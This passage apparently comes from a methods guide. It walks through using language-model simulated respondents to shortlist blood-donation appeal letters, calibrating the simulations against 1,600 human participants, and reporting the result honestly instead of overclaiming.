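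The simulation shortlists three letters and ranks letter F first. She registers the weighted estimator and her main test, which compares F with the current letter. To check the result with people, she then recruits 1,600 former donors, 400 for each shortlisted letter and 400 for the current one. She also simulates the same people and another 10,000 personas per letter. The human and simulated answers have a correlation of 0.35 and standard deviations of 25 and 15, which gives a weight of 0.56.

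| | Current letter | Letter F | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.0 | 45.6 | 4.6 |
| Simulations of the same people | 47.0 | 55.5 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 personas per letter | 47.6 | 55.3 | 7.7 |
| Calibrated estimate | 41.3 | 45.5 | 4.2 |

The 95% confidence interval is 1.1 to 8.1 for the human data alone and 0.9 to 7.4 after calibration. Calibration narrowed the interval about as much as asking 453 people per letter instead of 400 would have. The shortlist saved far more participants, because testing all twelve letters and the current one would have taken 5,200 people. But it may have left out the best letter, as the simulation did in 9 of the 24 past experiments.

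She may write, "We used a language model to shortlist three of twelve letters, a method whose shortlist had included the most effective appeal in 15 of 24 earlier experiments. Among former donors, letter F raised the stated likelihood of donating by 4.2 points out of 100 compared with the current letter (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.4, human data with statistical calibration)." The methods section gives the model version, the dates, the prompt, the number of prompts she tried and the two pass marks that were not met.

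An overclaim would read, "AI participants show that letter F increases blood donation by 7.7 points, especially among older people, because it makes them feel needed." The 7.7 is the uncorrected simulated effect, which is nearly twice the calibrated estimate and comes from a method that had just failed its test on effect sizes. The data cover what people said they would do, not whether they donated. On age, the simulation had done little better than chance. "Because it makes them feel needed" is a guess, which the service could test by sending some people a version of letter F without the passage about how much the service needs them.
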